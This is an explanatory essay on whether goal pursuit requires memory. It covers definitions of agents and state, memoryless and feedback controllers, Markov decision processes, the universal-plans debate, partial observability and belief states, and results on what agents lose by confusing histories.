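# Is memory necessary for agency? Stateless functions in loops and the role of training

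## What do agency, memory and state mean here?

In artificial intelligence and related fields, an agent is a system whose actions tend to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances. Memory is the retention of information about the past. Everyday explanations of behaviour usually combine the two. For example, a woman walks to the shop because she remembers that the milk ran out. But a simple thermostat keeps a room warm with no record of the temperature an hour ago. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, computes its output from the text it receives and retains nothing when the computation ends, yet engineers build systems around such models that work through long tasks. Whether pursuing a goal requires memory depends on the goal, the surroundings, what counts as memory and what counts as part of the system.

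### A thermostat beside a delivery robot

A thermostat and a delivery robot can introduce these terms. Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* describes a thermostat whose sensor gives one of two signals, "too cold" or "temperature OK". One rule turns the heating on at the first signal, and another turns it off at the second. *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook (2023), uses the example of a delivery robot that puts down a parcel to go and find a key. Afterwards, the robot needs to know where it left the parcel and where it has already looked for the key.

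An agent's *environment* is everything outside it that its actions affect and its observations come from, such as the room with its heater and windows, or the building with its corridors and doors. An *observation* is what the agent receives from the environment at one step, such as a temperature signal or a camera image. Textbooks often call this a percept. The *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. A *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's next action from its input.

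*State* is the information about the past needed to predict or choose what comes next. The thermostat's two rules need no state. Many real thermostats, though, switch on at a slightly lower temperature than they switch off, and between the two they keep doing whatever they were doing, so they need one bit of state to record whether the heating is on. The robot needs more, because a corridor looks the same to its camera whether or not the robot has already searched the next room, and the right move depends on whether it has.

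A *stateless function* keeps nothing between calls, so its output depends only on its present input. A square-root routine, for example, returns 3 for 9 however often a program has called it before. A *memoryless policy* depends only on the current observation. A stateless function can carry out a policy that depends on the entire past, because its input can include a complete written record of that past.

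### What an agent can use of its history

Poole and Mackworth separate two ways of describing what an agent does. A *transduction* is a function from the agent's history at a given time to its command at that time. *The Agent Function*, the corresponding passage in the first edition of their book, calls it "the most general specification of an agent". No agent can implement it directly, however, because no agent has direct access to its whole history. It has its current percept and whatever it has remembered. Poole and Mackworth call the remembered part the *belief state*, and they build a controller, meaning an implementation of a transduction, out of two functions:

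- remember(*s*, *p*) takes the present belief state and percept and gives the next belief state;
- do(*s*, *p*) takes the same two inputs and gives the command.

Their worked example is a household program that checks the price of toilet paper and the stock in the cupboard each day. It orders four dozen rolls if stock is under five dozen and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days, one dozen if stock is under a dozen, and otherwise nothing. The rule is written as a function of the history, but a controller can carry it out by storing only the last 20 prices and their average. Each day it adds (new − oldest)/20 to the average and discards the oldest price. A smaller controller stores only a running average and adds (new − average)/20 to it each day. This policy is slightly different because each price counts 19/20 as much as the next day's, so a price from 20 days ago still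 has about a third of the weight of today's. The difference hardly matters for buying toilet paper. The example shows how small a belief state can be when only a little of the past affects the choice.

This scheme sets no minimum size for the belief state. If only one belief state is possible, the remember function always returns the same state and the command depends on the percept alone, as in a thermostat. Wooldridge adds that for every agent with internal state, there is an agent that behaves identically and is described purely as a function of its history. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which description fits the machinery.

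Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, makes a parallel distinction between the *agent function*, which takes the entire percept history, and the *agent program*, which takes only the current percept because the environment supplies nothing else. If the action needs to depend on earlier percepts, the program has to store them. The chapter then classifies agents by design. A *simple reflex agent* selects its action from the current percept and ignores earlier ones. The chapter's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which senses its location and whether there is dirt there. It sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. A table of its responses to every percept sequence of length *T* would need 4^*T* entries, but ignoring the history reduces that to four.

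A *model-based reflex agent* keeps an internal state and updates it using some knowledge of how the world changes. Russell and Norvig give the example of an automated taxi following an older car, where a single video frame doesn't always show whether the red lights are brake lights or tail lights. The internal state can be just the previous frame, since comparing two frames shows whether lights have come on. They also note that internal state need not describe the world. Two taxis can be at the same junction at the same time but have different destinations, and that difference is in the taxis. A record carried from step to step can therefore hold the goal as well as facts about the world. The thermostat doesn't need to carry its goal in such a record only because its designer built the goal in.

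### Four places where the past can leave a trace

The textbook scheme puts all memory in one component inside the agent. In practice, information about the past can be stored in at least four places, and much of the confusion over whether a system "has memory" comes from mixing them up.

**Recurrent state** is state that a system keeps inside itself and updates from step to step, such as the robot's stored location for the parcel. A system can have recurrent state without a brain or a computer. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, describes how the tubes of its body thicken near food, so that the body's shape records where the food was and can affect how the organism responds when it meets food in that direction again.

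**Text or data handed back as input** is stored outside the function that uses it. Suppose the robot's builders replace its controller with a language model. After each step, an ordinary program appends a line to a transcript, such as "parcel left outside room 12", and sends the model the whole transcript with the next camera image. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the transcript is its only record of earlier steps. A *loop* is the surrounding process that calls the model repeatedly and feeds some of its output back in.

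**The surroundings** can also carry the record. The robot could stick tape on each door it has tried. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this idea. An *artifact* is an observation that the agent can make only if it has already made another, specific observation. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page when she stops. In the paper's small world, a folded page occurs only after an unfolded one, so the fold lets her infer that she saw an unfolded page earlier, even if she doesn't remember it. The paper proves that at least one observation can be removed from any history containing an artifact without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

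The definition is strict enough to exclude the warmth of a room as an artifact. The warmth is partly a trace of what the heater has been doing, but sunshine could have produced the same reading. The experiments in the same paper concern a looser notion of memory. Simulated agents learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path, and Martin and colleagues measured memory by the number of parameters each agent could learn. An agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path in view collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. That path was there from the beginning, so it was more like a signpost than a record of where the agent had been. The researchers also tested a path that forms during the interaction and report evidence of the effect there too.

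**Fixed weights** are the numbers that training leaves in a neural network and that determine what it computes. They hold traces of training, which ended before the current run began. Wiring and instinct can play the same role in other systems. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. Evolution has built into its behaviour the assumption that it has the ball, and nothing that happens along the way changes that assumption.

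| Where the trace sits | Thermostat | Delivery robot | Changes during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | none, in the two-rule version | stored location of the parcel | yes |
| Text or data handed back | none | transcript sent with each new image | yes |
| Surroundings | warmth of the room | tape on the doors already tried | yes |
| Fixed weights or design | the two rules and the target temperature | trained image recognition | no |

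People use "memory" for all of these. The slime-mould review defines it as the means by which information is stored and retrieved, which covers everything in the table. Poole and Mackworth use the word only for the belief state. Among people who build systems on language models, it mostly means stored text and databases. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, complain that papers claiming to study "agent memory" differ drastically in what they build and assume. Their survey divides the field into token-level memory (stored text and similar units), parametric memory (the weights) and latent memory (the network's internal activations), none of which includes Alice's folded page.

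A claim that a system has no memory is therefore uninformative unless we know which place it refers to. *External memory* covers transcripts, files and marks in the surroundings, but not recurrent state. It is clearer to refer to weights by their own name, because fixed weights contain nothing about the run in progress. However much the robot was trained beforehand, its weights don't record where it put this morning's parcel.

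### Definitions of "agent" with and without a memory clause

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent". Wooldridge found little consensus beyond the idea that autonomy is central, and he settled on a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. Any control system can meet that definition, including a thermostat. Poole and Mackworth likewise count the thermostat as an agent in *Agents Situated in Environments*, another section of their book. They say its preferences are embedded in it, even though it arguably does not know them. Flint's *Feedback is central to agency* focuses instead on the feedback loop between a device and the world, in which the device's behaviour steers the whole towards a target in a wide variety of environments. None of these three accounts includes a condition about memory.

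Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions from readers on Twitter before writing *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. His own definition is "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model and tools are actions, such as running a search, that the model can request. He leaves memory out of the definition because he thinks mentioning it would be redundant. He argues that the loop already has memory built in, because the earlier steps of the conversation go back to the model and serve as its short-term memory. His definition therefore doesn't support the view that agents can do without a record of the past.

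Other writers require memory for agency. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three minimum requirements: measurable impact on the environment, goal-directed behaviour with multi-step planning, and "state awareness", a representation of the environment that the system updates and that persists between interactions. Stateless and purely reactive systems do not qualify. Bent derives these criteria partly from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which is a little odd, since their chapter counts the reflex vacuum cleaner as an agent and, under stated conditions, a rational one. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent by four components: a goal specification, a generator that works out courses of action while the system runs, an interface to the environment, and memory, meaning accumulated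 state that persists across interactions. This definition excludes stateless language models. It also excludes controllers that execute a policy their developers fixed in advance, so the thermostat would not qualify even with memory.

Bent and Foster both have practical reasons for including memory in their definitions. Bent wants research results to be comparable and policy to use terms with a clear meaning. Foster wants to identify systems that cause particular engineering problems, some of which arise only where state accumulates, such as the loss of useful context when a system is shut down. Requiring memory is sensible for those purposes, but it isn't evidence that pursuing a goal requires memory, because the definition already assumes it. Nor does leaving memory out of a definition prove that a system can pursue a goal without it.

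The definitions also differ less in how they classify actual machines than their wording suggests. Foster denies that a language model by itself is an agent, but accepts as one a system that embeds the model in a persistent loop and accumulates state. Willison's definition covers much the same system. That system's memory lies outside the model, so whether "the agent" has memory depends on whether the term refers to the model or the whole system. Bent and Foster would not call a thermostat an agent, but they need not deny that it keeps the room warm.

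However we define these terms, two questions remain about tasks and mechanisms. For which goals and environments can a policy that sees only the current observation do as well as one that can use the history? Where it can't, does the missing information have to be inside the system, or would a transcript or a strip of tape work equally well? The robot in the corridor can't tell from the camera image whether it has already searched the next room, so it has to guess unless the answer is recorded somewhere.

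## Can a system with no memory pursue a goal?

A system with no memory can pursue a goal if each observation contains enough information to choose the next action. The two-rule thermostat is a simple case. The same holds for any problem in which the past affects the future only through the present situation, including some problems that seem to require a plan.

### Fixed sequences and feedback

Flint's *Feedback is central to agency* compares two ways to build a self-driving car. If the car only has to follow a precisely known path between two precisely known places, its builders can hardcode every turn. If other vehicles are on the road in unknown positions, the car's behaviour has to depend on its sensors. For example, it could move slightly left whenever a vehicle on its right is too close.

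A cart on a straight track shows why the second approach copes with disturbances. The cart starts 8 metres from its target. One controller plays a fixed sequence of moves: 4 metres, then 2, then 1, and so on, halving each time. A feedback controller measures the remaining distance at each step and moves the cart half of it. If nothing interferes, the two controllers move the cart identically. But suppose somebody pushes the cart back 3 metres after its second move, when it is 2 metres from the target. The moves left in the fixed sequence add up to only 2 metres, so the cart finishes 3 metres short. The feedback controller measures 5 metres, moves the cart 2.5, and keeps halving the remaining distance. It needs no information about the push itself, because the next measurement already includes its effect.

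The controller for the fixed sequence needs memory to keep track of which move comes next, while the feedback controller stores nothing.

Some feedback controllers use memory. Flint's examples include PID controllers, a standard industrial design that combines the present error with a running sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. The running sum is a small recurrent state, which helps when, for example, a steady wind pushes the cart back 1 metre after every move. The halving rule then gets stuck 2 metres short, where each move gains 1 metre and the wind pushes the cart back by the same amount. A running sum would keep growing and eventually make the moves large enough to close the gap. A memoryless rule could also solve the problem by adding a metre to every move, but only if its designer knew about the wind or the cart could sense it.

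### Why the present state can be enough

A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical model of choices made one step at a time. It has a set of states, a set of actions and two functions. *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, a number that measures how well the step serves the goal. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process reached that state. In a *discounted* process, a reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The aim is to maximize the expected discounted total.

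The process is *fully observed* if the agent observes the state itself at each step. The agent then has everything about the past that matters for the future, so a record of earlier steps can't add useful information.

*Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of policy for such a process. A history-dependent policy can use all the states and actions so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state, though its rule may change between time steps. A stationary policy applies the same rule to the current state at every step, so it needs no memory in a fully observed process.

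Let *V*(*s*) be the best expected total that any policy can achieve from state *s*. It satisfies the *Bellman optimality equation*:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the average discounted value of the state it leads to. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a proof that the equation has exactly one solution when the sets of states and actions are finite. An agent that always takes an action attaining the maximum follows an optimal policy, and no history-dependent policy does better.

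The solution is unique because of the discount. Putting any guess for *V* into the right-hand side gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most *d* in every state, the new ones differ by at most γ*d*, because the rewards and probabilities are the same and the guesses are multiplied by γ. Repeating the calculation therefore shrinks the difference between any two starting guesses towards zero.

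Using history doesn't help an agent do better. Suppose an agent acts for *N* steps by any rule, including one that uses its whole history, and then receives a final reward of *V*(*s*) for the state *s* it has reached. At the last step, the immediate reward plus the discounted final reward is worth at most *V* of the state the agent acts from, because the Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions. The same bound then applies to the step before, and so on back to the start, so the whole run is worth at most *V* of the starting state. As *N* grows, discounting makes the final reward negligible. The memoryless policy that takes a maximising action in every state reaches the bound at each step, so no policy can do better.

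The result depends on the agent observing the full state of the world. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that when the agent sees only part of the world, there may be no single memoryless policy that is best from every state of the world.

### A five-cell corridor

A walker moves left or right, one cell at a time, in a corridor of five cells numbered from left to right. Stepping left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. Other moves bring no reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

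If we start with a guess of 0 for every cell and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, the first pass gives cell 4 a value of 1, because one step right earns the reward. The second gives cell 3 a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third gives cell 2 a value of 0.81, the fourth gives cell 1 a value of 0.729, and further passes change nothing.

| Current cell | Worth of stepping left | Worth of stepping right | Value |
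|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

Stepping right is best in every cell. We can also use the table to check the policy "always step right". According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a deterministic stationary policy is optimal exactly when its own values satisfy the Bellman equation, so we only need to confirm that stepping left once would not improve the result in any cell.

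Suppose the walker has reached cell 4 and somebody pushes it back to cell 2. If it is following a list of four steps to the right, written for a start in cell 1, it has one step remaining and ends in cell 3. The policy instead takes it through cells 3 and 4 to cell 5. The push sets the walker back two steps, so its prospects fall from 1 to 0.81, but the best action from cell 2 is the same whether or not it was pushed there.

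If each attempted step fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the walker where it was, the values for cells 1 to 4 fall to about 0.66, 0.75, 0.86 and 0.98, but stepping right is still the best move everywhere. Remembering failed steps wouldn't help the walker, because the chance of failure is the same each time.

A deadline can change whether the walker needs memory. If entering cell 1 earns a prize of 0.1 and also ends the run, a walker in cell 2 with three or more moves left should go right for the larger prize. With only one or two moves left, it can't reach that prize and should go left. The best policy is now a Markov policy whose rule changes with time. The walker can still do without memory if it can see a clock, but otherwise it has to count its moves.

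Finding the values took working memory, since each pass used the results of the one before. But the walker can follow the finished policy without keeping any of those results.

### Bodies that do part of the work

In the corridor, the policy is simple because the task is simple. A simple policy can also produce complicated behaviour when much of the complexity comes from the body and surroundings. The classic examples are the vehicles in Valentino Braitenberg's thought experiments, published in 1984. One has a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor run faster. When a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns left towards the lamp. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side instead, the vehicle turns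 away.

Both versions are memoryless because each wheel's speed depends only on the light reaching one sensor at that moment. If the first vehicle is turned slightly away from the lamp, it turns back. Its abilities are limited, because light from a lamp directly behind it may not reach the sensors.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, use the vehicles to introduce "cheap design", the principle that a controller can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. They also describe the Passive Dynamic Walker, a mechanical pair of legs that walks down a slope under gravity with no active control. Human walking is partly passive too. The leg on the ground needs active control, but the other leg swings mainly because of gravity and its physical properties.

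Their theory describes the loop between controller and world with three probabilistic functions:

- the sensor function gives the sensor reading for each state of the world;
- the policy gives the action for each sensor reading;
- the world function gives the next state of the world for each present state and action.

The robot's body counts as part of the world, and its behaviour is the resulting sequence of world states. Two policies are equivalent if they produce the same behaviour. For example, if a leg is already against its mechanical stop, a command to push it harder may have the same effect as no command. Policies that differ only in their responses to sensor readings that never occur are also equivalent. Real sensor readings are a small and structured subset of the conceivable ones, and bodies can't move instantly from one place to another, so a great many policies are equivalent.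 A controller only needs to be able to produce one policy from each group of equivalent policies.

Montúfar and colleagues calculated how much smaller a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, can be if it only has to produce every possible behaviour of a particular body in particular surroundings. It can be drastically smaller than a network that can approximate every possible policy, which needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially. The researchers tested the theory on a six-legged walking machine and report that the network could not be made much smaller than the size the theory predicted would be sufficient.

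The policies in this theory respond only to the current sensor reading, so "every possible behaviour" means every behaviour that some memoryless policy could produce. The result therefore shows that a memoryless controller can often be much smaller than the number of its possible inputs would suggest, but not that a small memoryless controller can match one with memory. An earlier argument among planning researchers centred on that number of inputs.

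### The dispute over universal plans

A classical planner takes a starting state and a goal and produces a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed specifying only the goal. His planner would work out a reaction for every situation it anticipated, and events would determine which reactions the robot used. If somebody knocked over a half-built tower of blocks, the robot would carry out the reaction for the new arrangement.

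Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) defines a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to actions that the agent can execute at once. In this report's terms, that is a memoryless policy. Ginsberg argued that the idea is impractical because most such functions are far too large to write out in full.

His argument compares the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits. A robot with *n* sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and a single action to take or not take has 2^*n* combinations of readings and therefore 2^(2^*n*) possible plans. Three sensors give 8 situations and 256 plans. The circuits are made of gates, simple components with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any sensor or any gate, so *g* gates make at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1) different circuits. For most plans to have a circuit,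 there must be about as many circuits as plans. That takes about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 15 billion with 40. Ginsberg says the number of gates grows on the order of 2^*n*. Allowing more actions hardly changes the result, and he argues that it also holds for approximate plans, since even deciding whether to act at all can need a circuit of that size.

Ginsberg assumes that the sensors are independent, so any combination of readings is possible, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. By making the second assumption, he grants that memory isn't needed. His alternative to a universal plan, a system that works out what to do when the situation arises, can start from the current readings alone.

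Ginsberg's main example is the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) situations. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for it, but Ginsberg objected that the plan relied on sensors made for the problem, including one that reported how much of the word was already complete. He thought chess was worse because moving one piece by a single square can change which move is best, so there may be no compact rule.

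Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument is about arbitrary functions and isn't specific to action. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible because the required computation would be exponential in the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and he expected the relation between perception and action to have structure too. He illustrated this with Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of blocks. Its central controller has only 152 gates, and he ran it on a problem with 45 blocks and about 10^56 possible arrangements.

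Blockhead is strong evidence against the idea that the controller must grow with the number of situations, but it isn't a memoryless system. Its visual component keeps a handful of markers on points of interest, such as the next block to copy and the top of the new stack, and their positions persist from step to step. Chapman gives this state as a second reason why Ginsberg's argument doesn't apply to his work, including Pengi, an earlier program he wrote with Philip Agre. In the original fruitcake task, though, all the blocks are in view and the word is fixed, so markers would save the system from finding the relevant blocks again at every step but wouldn't provide any information that the scene lacks.

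In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), Schoppers defended his plans as a trade of storage for speed, in which the agent stores reactions to whole classes of situations so that it can respond quickly. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he rejected the assumption that sensor readings are independent. A world of *N* blocks has roughly *N*^*N* states, but he found that his universal plans for it grew only in proportion to *N*^3. They grew this slowly because they used variables, which let a single rule about "whichever block is on top of the one I need" replace a separate rule for each pair of blocks.

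These replies answer the counting argument as a general objection. The argument shows that most functions are enormous, but a robot needs only one, and functions that are useful in an orderly world are not typical. Ginsberg had accepted that a plan could be small in principle, and had asked for a reason to expect it in practice. The blocks world example gives a reason for tasks with blocks, but does little to settle the question for chess.

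### Small plans, fast plans and replanning

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Backstrom strengthened the size objection with a proof. They showed that for some families of problems, no universal plan can be small, fast and complete unless a hierarchy of complexity classes that most theorists believe to be infinite collapses to its second level. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and complete if it always reaches the goal when the goal is reachable.

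The proof uses a standard hard problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a logical formula. For each *n*, Jonsson and Backstrom built one planning world and one goal for all formulas of a certain type with *n* variables. The formula determines only the starting state, and the goal is reachable exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Running a small, fast and complete universal plan from that state would therefore decide any of these formulas quickly.

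Adding memory wouldn't remove this limit, because the obstacle is the amount of computation the task requires. Any solution in Jonsson and Backstrom's construction takes at most 8*n*^3 + 2*n* actions, so if a fast controller with a modest amount of memory always succeeded, it would also decide the formulas quickly. Jonsson and Backstrom also mention that Bart Selman had briefly studied universal plans with internal state, with discouraging results.

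If either limit is removed, complete memoryless plans are easy to construct. One option is an exponentially large table in which the agent can quickly find the entry for its current state. The other is a small program that may run for a very long time. At each step it computes a shortest plan from the current state to the goal, outputs the first action and discards the rest. It does all the planning that Ginsberg asked for but keeps nothing from one step to the next.

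A system that carries out only the first action of its plan, then forgets the plan and makes a new one, has to use a shortest plan each time. Suppose the goal is an open window and a lamp in the room is irrelevant. A careless planner produces "switch the lamp off, then open the window" when the lamp is on, and "switch the lamp on, then open the window" when it is off. Either plan would work if carried out in full, but a system that replans after the first action will switch the lamp on and off forever. Shortest plans prevent this because each action leaves the goal one step closer. A system that remembered its plan could use the careless planner and still open the window.

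Ginsberg's article also contains an example that has more to do with memory than size. He imagines stacking two blocks while a baby wanders about and moves the first block whenever he goes to fetch the second. After this has happened twice, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. He uses the example to show how many sensor readings can affect a decision, such as where the baby is and whose baby it is. But he would change tactics partly because the baby has already moved the block twice, and there may be no sign of that in the room.

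## When does pursuing a goal require memory?

Pursuing a goal requires memory when two situations look the same to the agent but call for different actions, and the agent can only tell them apart by what happened earlier. The delivery robot faces this problem at every closed door. In some tasks, choosing at random works nearly as well as keeping a record, while in others forgetting turns ten steps into thousands.

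### Partial observation and belief states

A *partially observable Markov decision process* has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards as the fully observed kind, but the agent doesn't see the state. Instead it receives an observation *o*, with a probability *Z*(*o* | *s*) that depends on the state *s*. Several states may fit the latest observation, and the history can make some of them more likely than others. The *belief state* is the probability of each state given that history:

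*b*(*s*) = Pr(the state is *s* | the history so far)

*The Agent Function* uses the same phrase for everything an agent has remembered, and lists a probability distribution as one example. Here the phrase means only the distribution.

Suppose the robot's key is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and searching the right room finds it four times out of five. A failed search of room 1 multiplies that room's 25% by 0.2. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% gives room 1 about 6% and each of the others about 31%. A failed search of room 2 then leaves about 8% each for rooms 1 and 2 and 42% each for rooms 3 and 4. Searching the two rooms in the opposite order would give the same numbers, so the robot can forget the order and keep only the four probabilities.

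In general, after action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

*b′*(*s′*) = *Z*(*o* | *s′*) × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ *N*

where the sum runs over all states *s* and *N* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief state can replace the whole history because it is enough for both predicting and updating. The chance of each next observation and the expected reward of each action are averages over the states, weighted by *b*, so two histories that produce the same belief also produce the same predictions. The formula then gives the next belief without using the history. The agent can always compute its own belief, so a process whose states are beliefs is fully observed, and the Bellman argument for such processes applies. An agent that acts on its current belief can therefore do as well as one that uses the whole history.

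*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats recurrent networks, stored text and external memory banks as different ways of approximating this belief, and concludes that memory is "a theoretical necessity". That conclusion needs further argument because, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the classical results show that a belief state is enough for optimal control, but not that an agent must have one.

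An agent that keeps a record can also lose information by making the record too definite. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes memory systems for language-model agents for storing firm conclusions drawn from uncertain evidence. If the robot writes "not in room 1" after one failed search, and does the same for the other three rooms, its notes rule out every room. The belief state, however, is back to 25% for each room, so the robot should search again.

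### Two places that look the same

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses an example with two places to show what an agent can lose by having no memory. Both places produce the same observation, and the agent can take action A or action B. A is right in place 1, and B is right in place 2. A right action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other place. A wrong action earns a reward of -1 and leaves the agent where it is.

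With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the same rewards starting one step later are worth 9. An agent that could see which place it was in would earn 10. A deterministic memoryless policy has only one observation to respond to, so it must always choose A or always choose B. "Always A" earns 1 in place 1, moves to place 2, and then loses 1 at every step, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8.

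| Policy | Start in place 1 | Start in place 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −8 | −10 |
| Always B | −10 | −8 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Alternate, beginning with A | 10 | 8 |

The coin beats both fixed actions because it is right half the time wherever the agent is. Biasing the coin doesn't help if the agent is equally likely to start in either place. Let *p* be the probability of choosing A. After A the agent is always in place 2, because A moves it there when right and leaves it there when wrong. After B it is always in place 1. From the second step on, the agent is therefore in place 2 with probability *p*, where its expected reward is 1 − 2*p*, and in place 1 with probability 1 − *p*, where its expected reward is 2*p* − 1. The average is −(2*p* − 1)², which is zero for a fair coin and negative for any other.

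The same fact explains why one bit of memory is enough. However uncertain the agent is at the start, after one step it can infer exactly where it is from its last action, so one bit recording whether that action was A captures its whole belief state. An agent that alternates actions uses that bit. If it starts in the wrong place, it makes only one mistake and receives 2 less reward in total than an agent that can see where it is.

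Multiplying the rewards and penalties by *R* multiplies every figure in the table by *R*. A large enough *R* can therefore make 10*R* exceed both −8*R* and the zero from flipping a coin by as much as we like. From this, Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce the reward by an arbitrarily large amount, and that randomness recovers only part of the loss.

When an agent without memory has plenty of time, a random policy does better than a deterministic one. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes a three-state process in which the agent must take two different actions to reach the last state, but the first two states look the same. A deterministic memoryless policy repeats one action and never reaches the last state, while a policy that picks actions at random reaches it with probability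 1. In a similar example from Kaelbling (1996), a robot looking for a printer takes infinitely many steps on average under any deterministic memoryless policy.

How much time random choices add depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose a robot has to pass ten junctions that look identical, each with one correct turn and one wrong turn, and it has learned the correct sequence. If it counts the junctions, it needs ten moves. If it tosses a coin at each junction and a wrong turn leaves it where it is, it needs 20 moves on average. But if a wrong turn sends it back to the beginning, it needs ten correct tosses in a row, which takes 2,046 moves on average.

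### Finding a good policy with little memory

Even when a good memoryless policy exists, it may be hard to find. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for a partially observable process is *NP-hard*. A method that always found it quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and most theorists believe that none exists.

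In a fully observed process, the best action in one state never conflicts with the best action in another, so a designer can use the Bellman equation to choose each state's action separately. When states share an observation, an agent without memory has to choose its action the same way in each of them. A choice that helps in one state can do harm in another, and it also changes how often the agent ends up in each. Singh and colleagues construct a process with a single decision, in which choosing one action more often raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another. No policy is best for both observations, so the designer has to compare whole policies.

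A limited memory doesn't remove this difficulty. A *finite-state controller* has a fixed number of memory states, and at each step it chooses both an action and its next memory state. *My Brain is Full* observes that such a controller is the same as a memoryless policy for a larger process, in which each state combines a world state and a memory state, so the hardness results for memoryless policies still apply. Adding memory also quickly increases the number of candidates. With ten observations and four actions, there are 4^10, or about a million, deterministic memoryless policies. With one bit of memory, the controller has eight combinations of action and next memory state to choose from for each of 20 combinations of observation and current memory state, which gives 8^20, or about 10^18, candidates.

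Tracking the exact belief state avoids that search but is also difficult. Singh and colleagues note that even a finite number of world states can produce a continuous space of beliefs, and that most methods for estimating the state rely on strong assumptions, such as knowing the number of states in advance. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, describe these methods as notoriously computationally demanding and study random memoryless policies as an alternative.

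NP-hardness describes the worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies can perform fairly well in many partially observable tasks, and that some standard learning methods often find good ones. An agent with partial observations therefore needs memory only if the hidden information would change what it should do by enough to matter.

### What an agent loses by confusing two histories

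Nayebi turns this condition into a theorem about bets. In his set-up, a *test* consists of a fixed series of actions and a possible outcome, and the agent bets on whether the outcome will occur. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the outcome has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent that can tell the histories apart wins 80% of its bets. An agent whose memory is the same after both has to bet the same way, or randomize with the same probabilities. Either bet wins 80% of the time after one history and 20% after the other, so the agent wins 50% on average. Its *regret*, meaning its shortfall as a fraction of the best possible result, is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5%.

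More generally, let the outcome's probability be at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. (This γ measures how far the probabilities are from even odds and has nothing to do with discounting.) If an agent's memory confuses two such histories in a share *q* of the cases on which it is tested, its average regret is at least

*q* × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

With γ = 0.3 and *q* = 1, this gives the same 37.5%. An agent with low regret can't confuse many pairs of this kind, whatever its design and however it learned. The theorem only covers distinctions that affect performance on the tests. If no task depends on whether the robot searched room 1 before room 2, it can have low regret without remembering the order.

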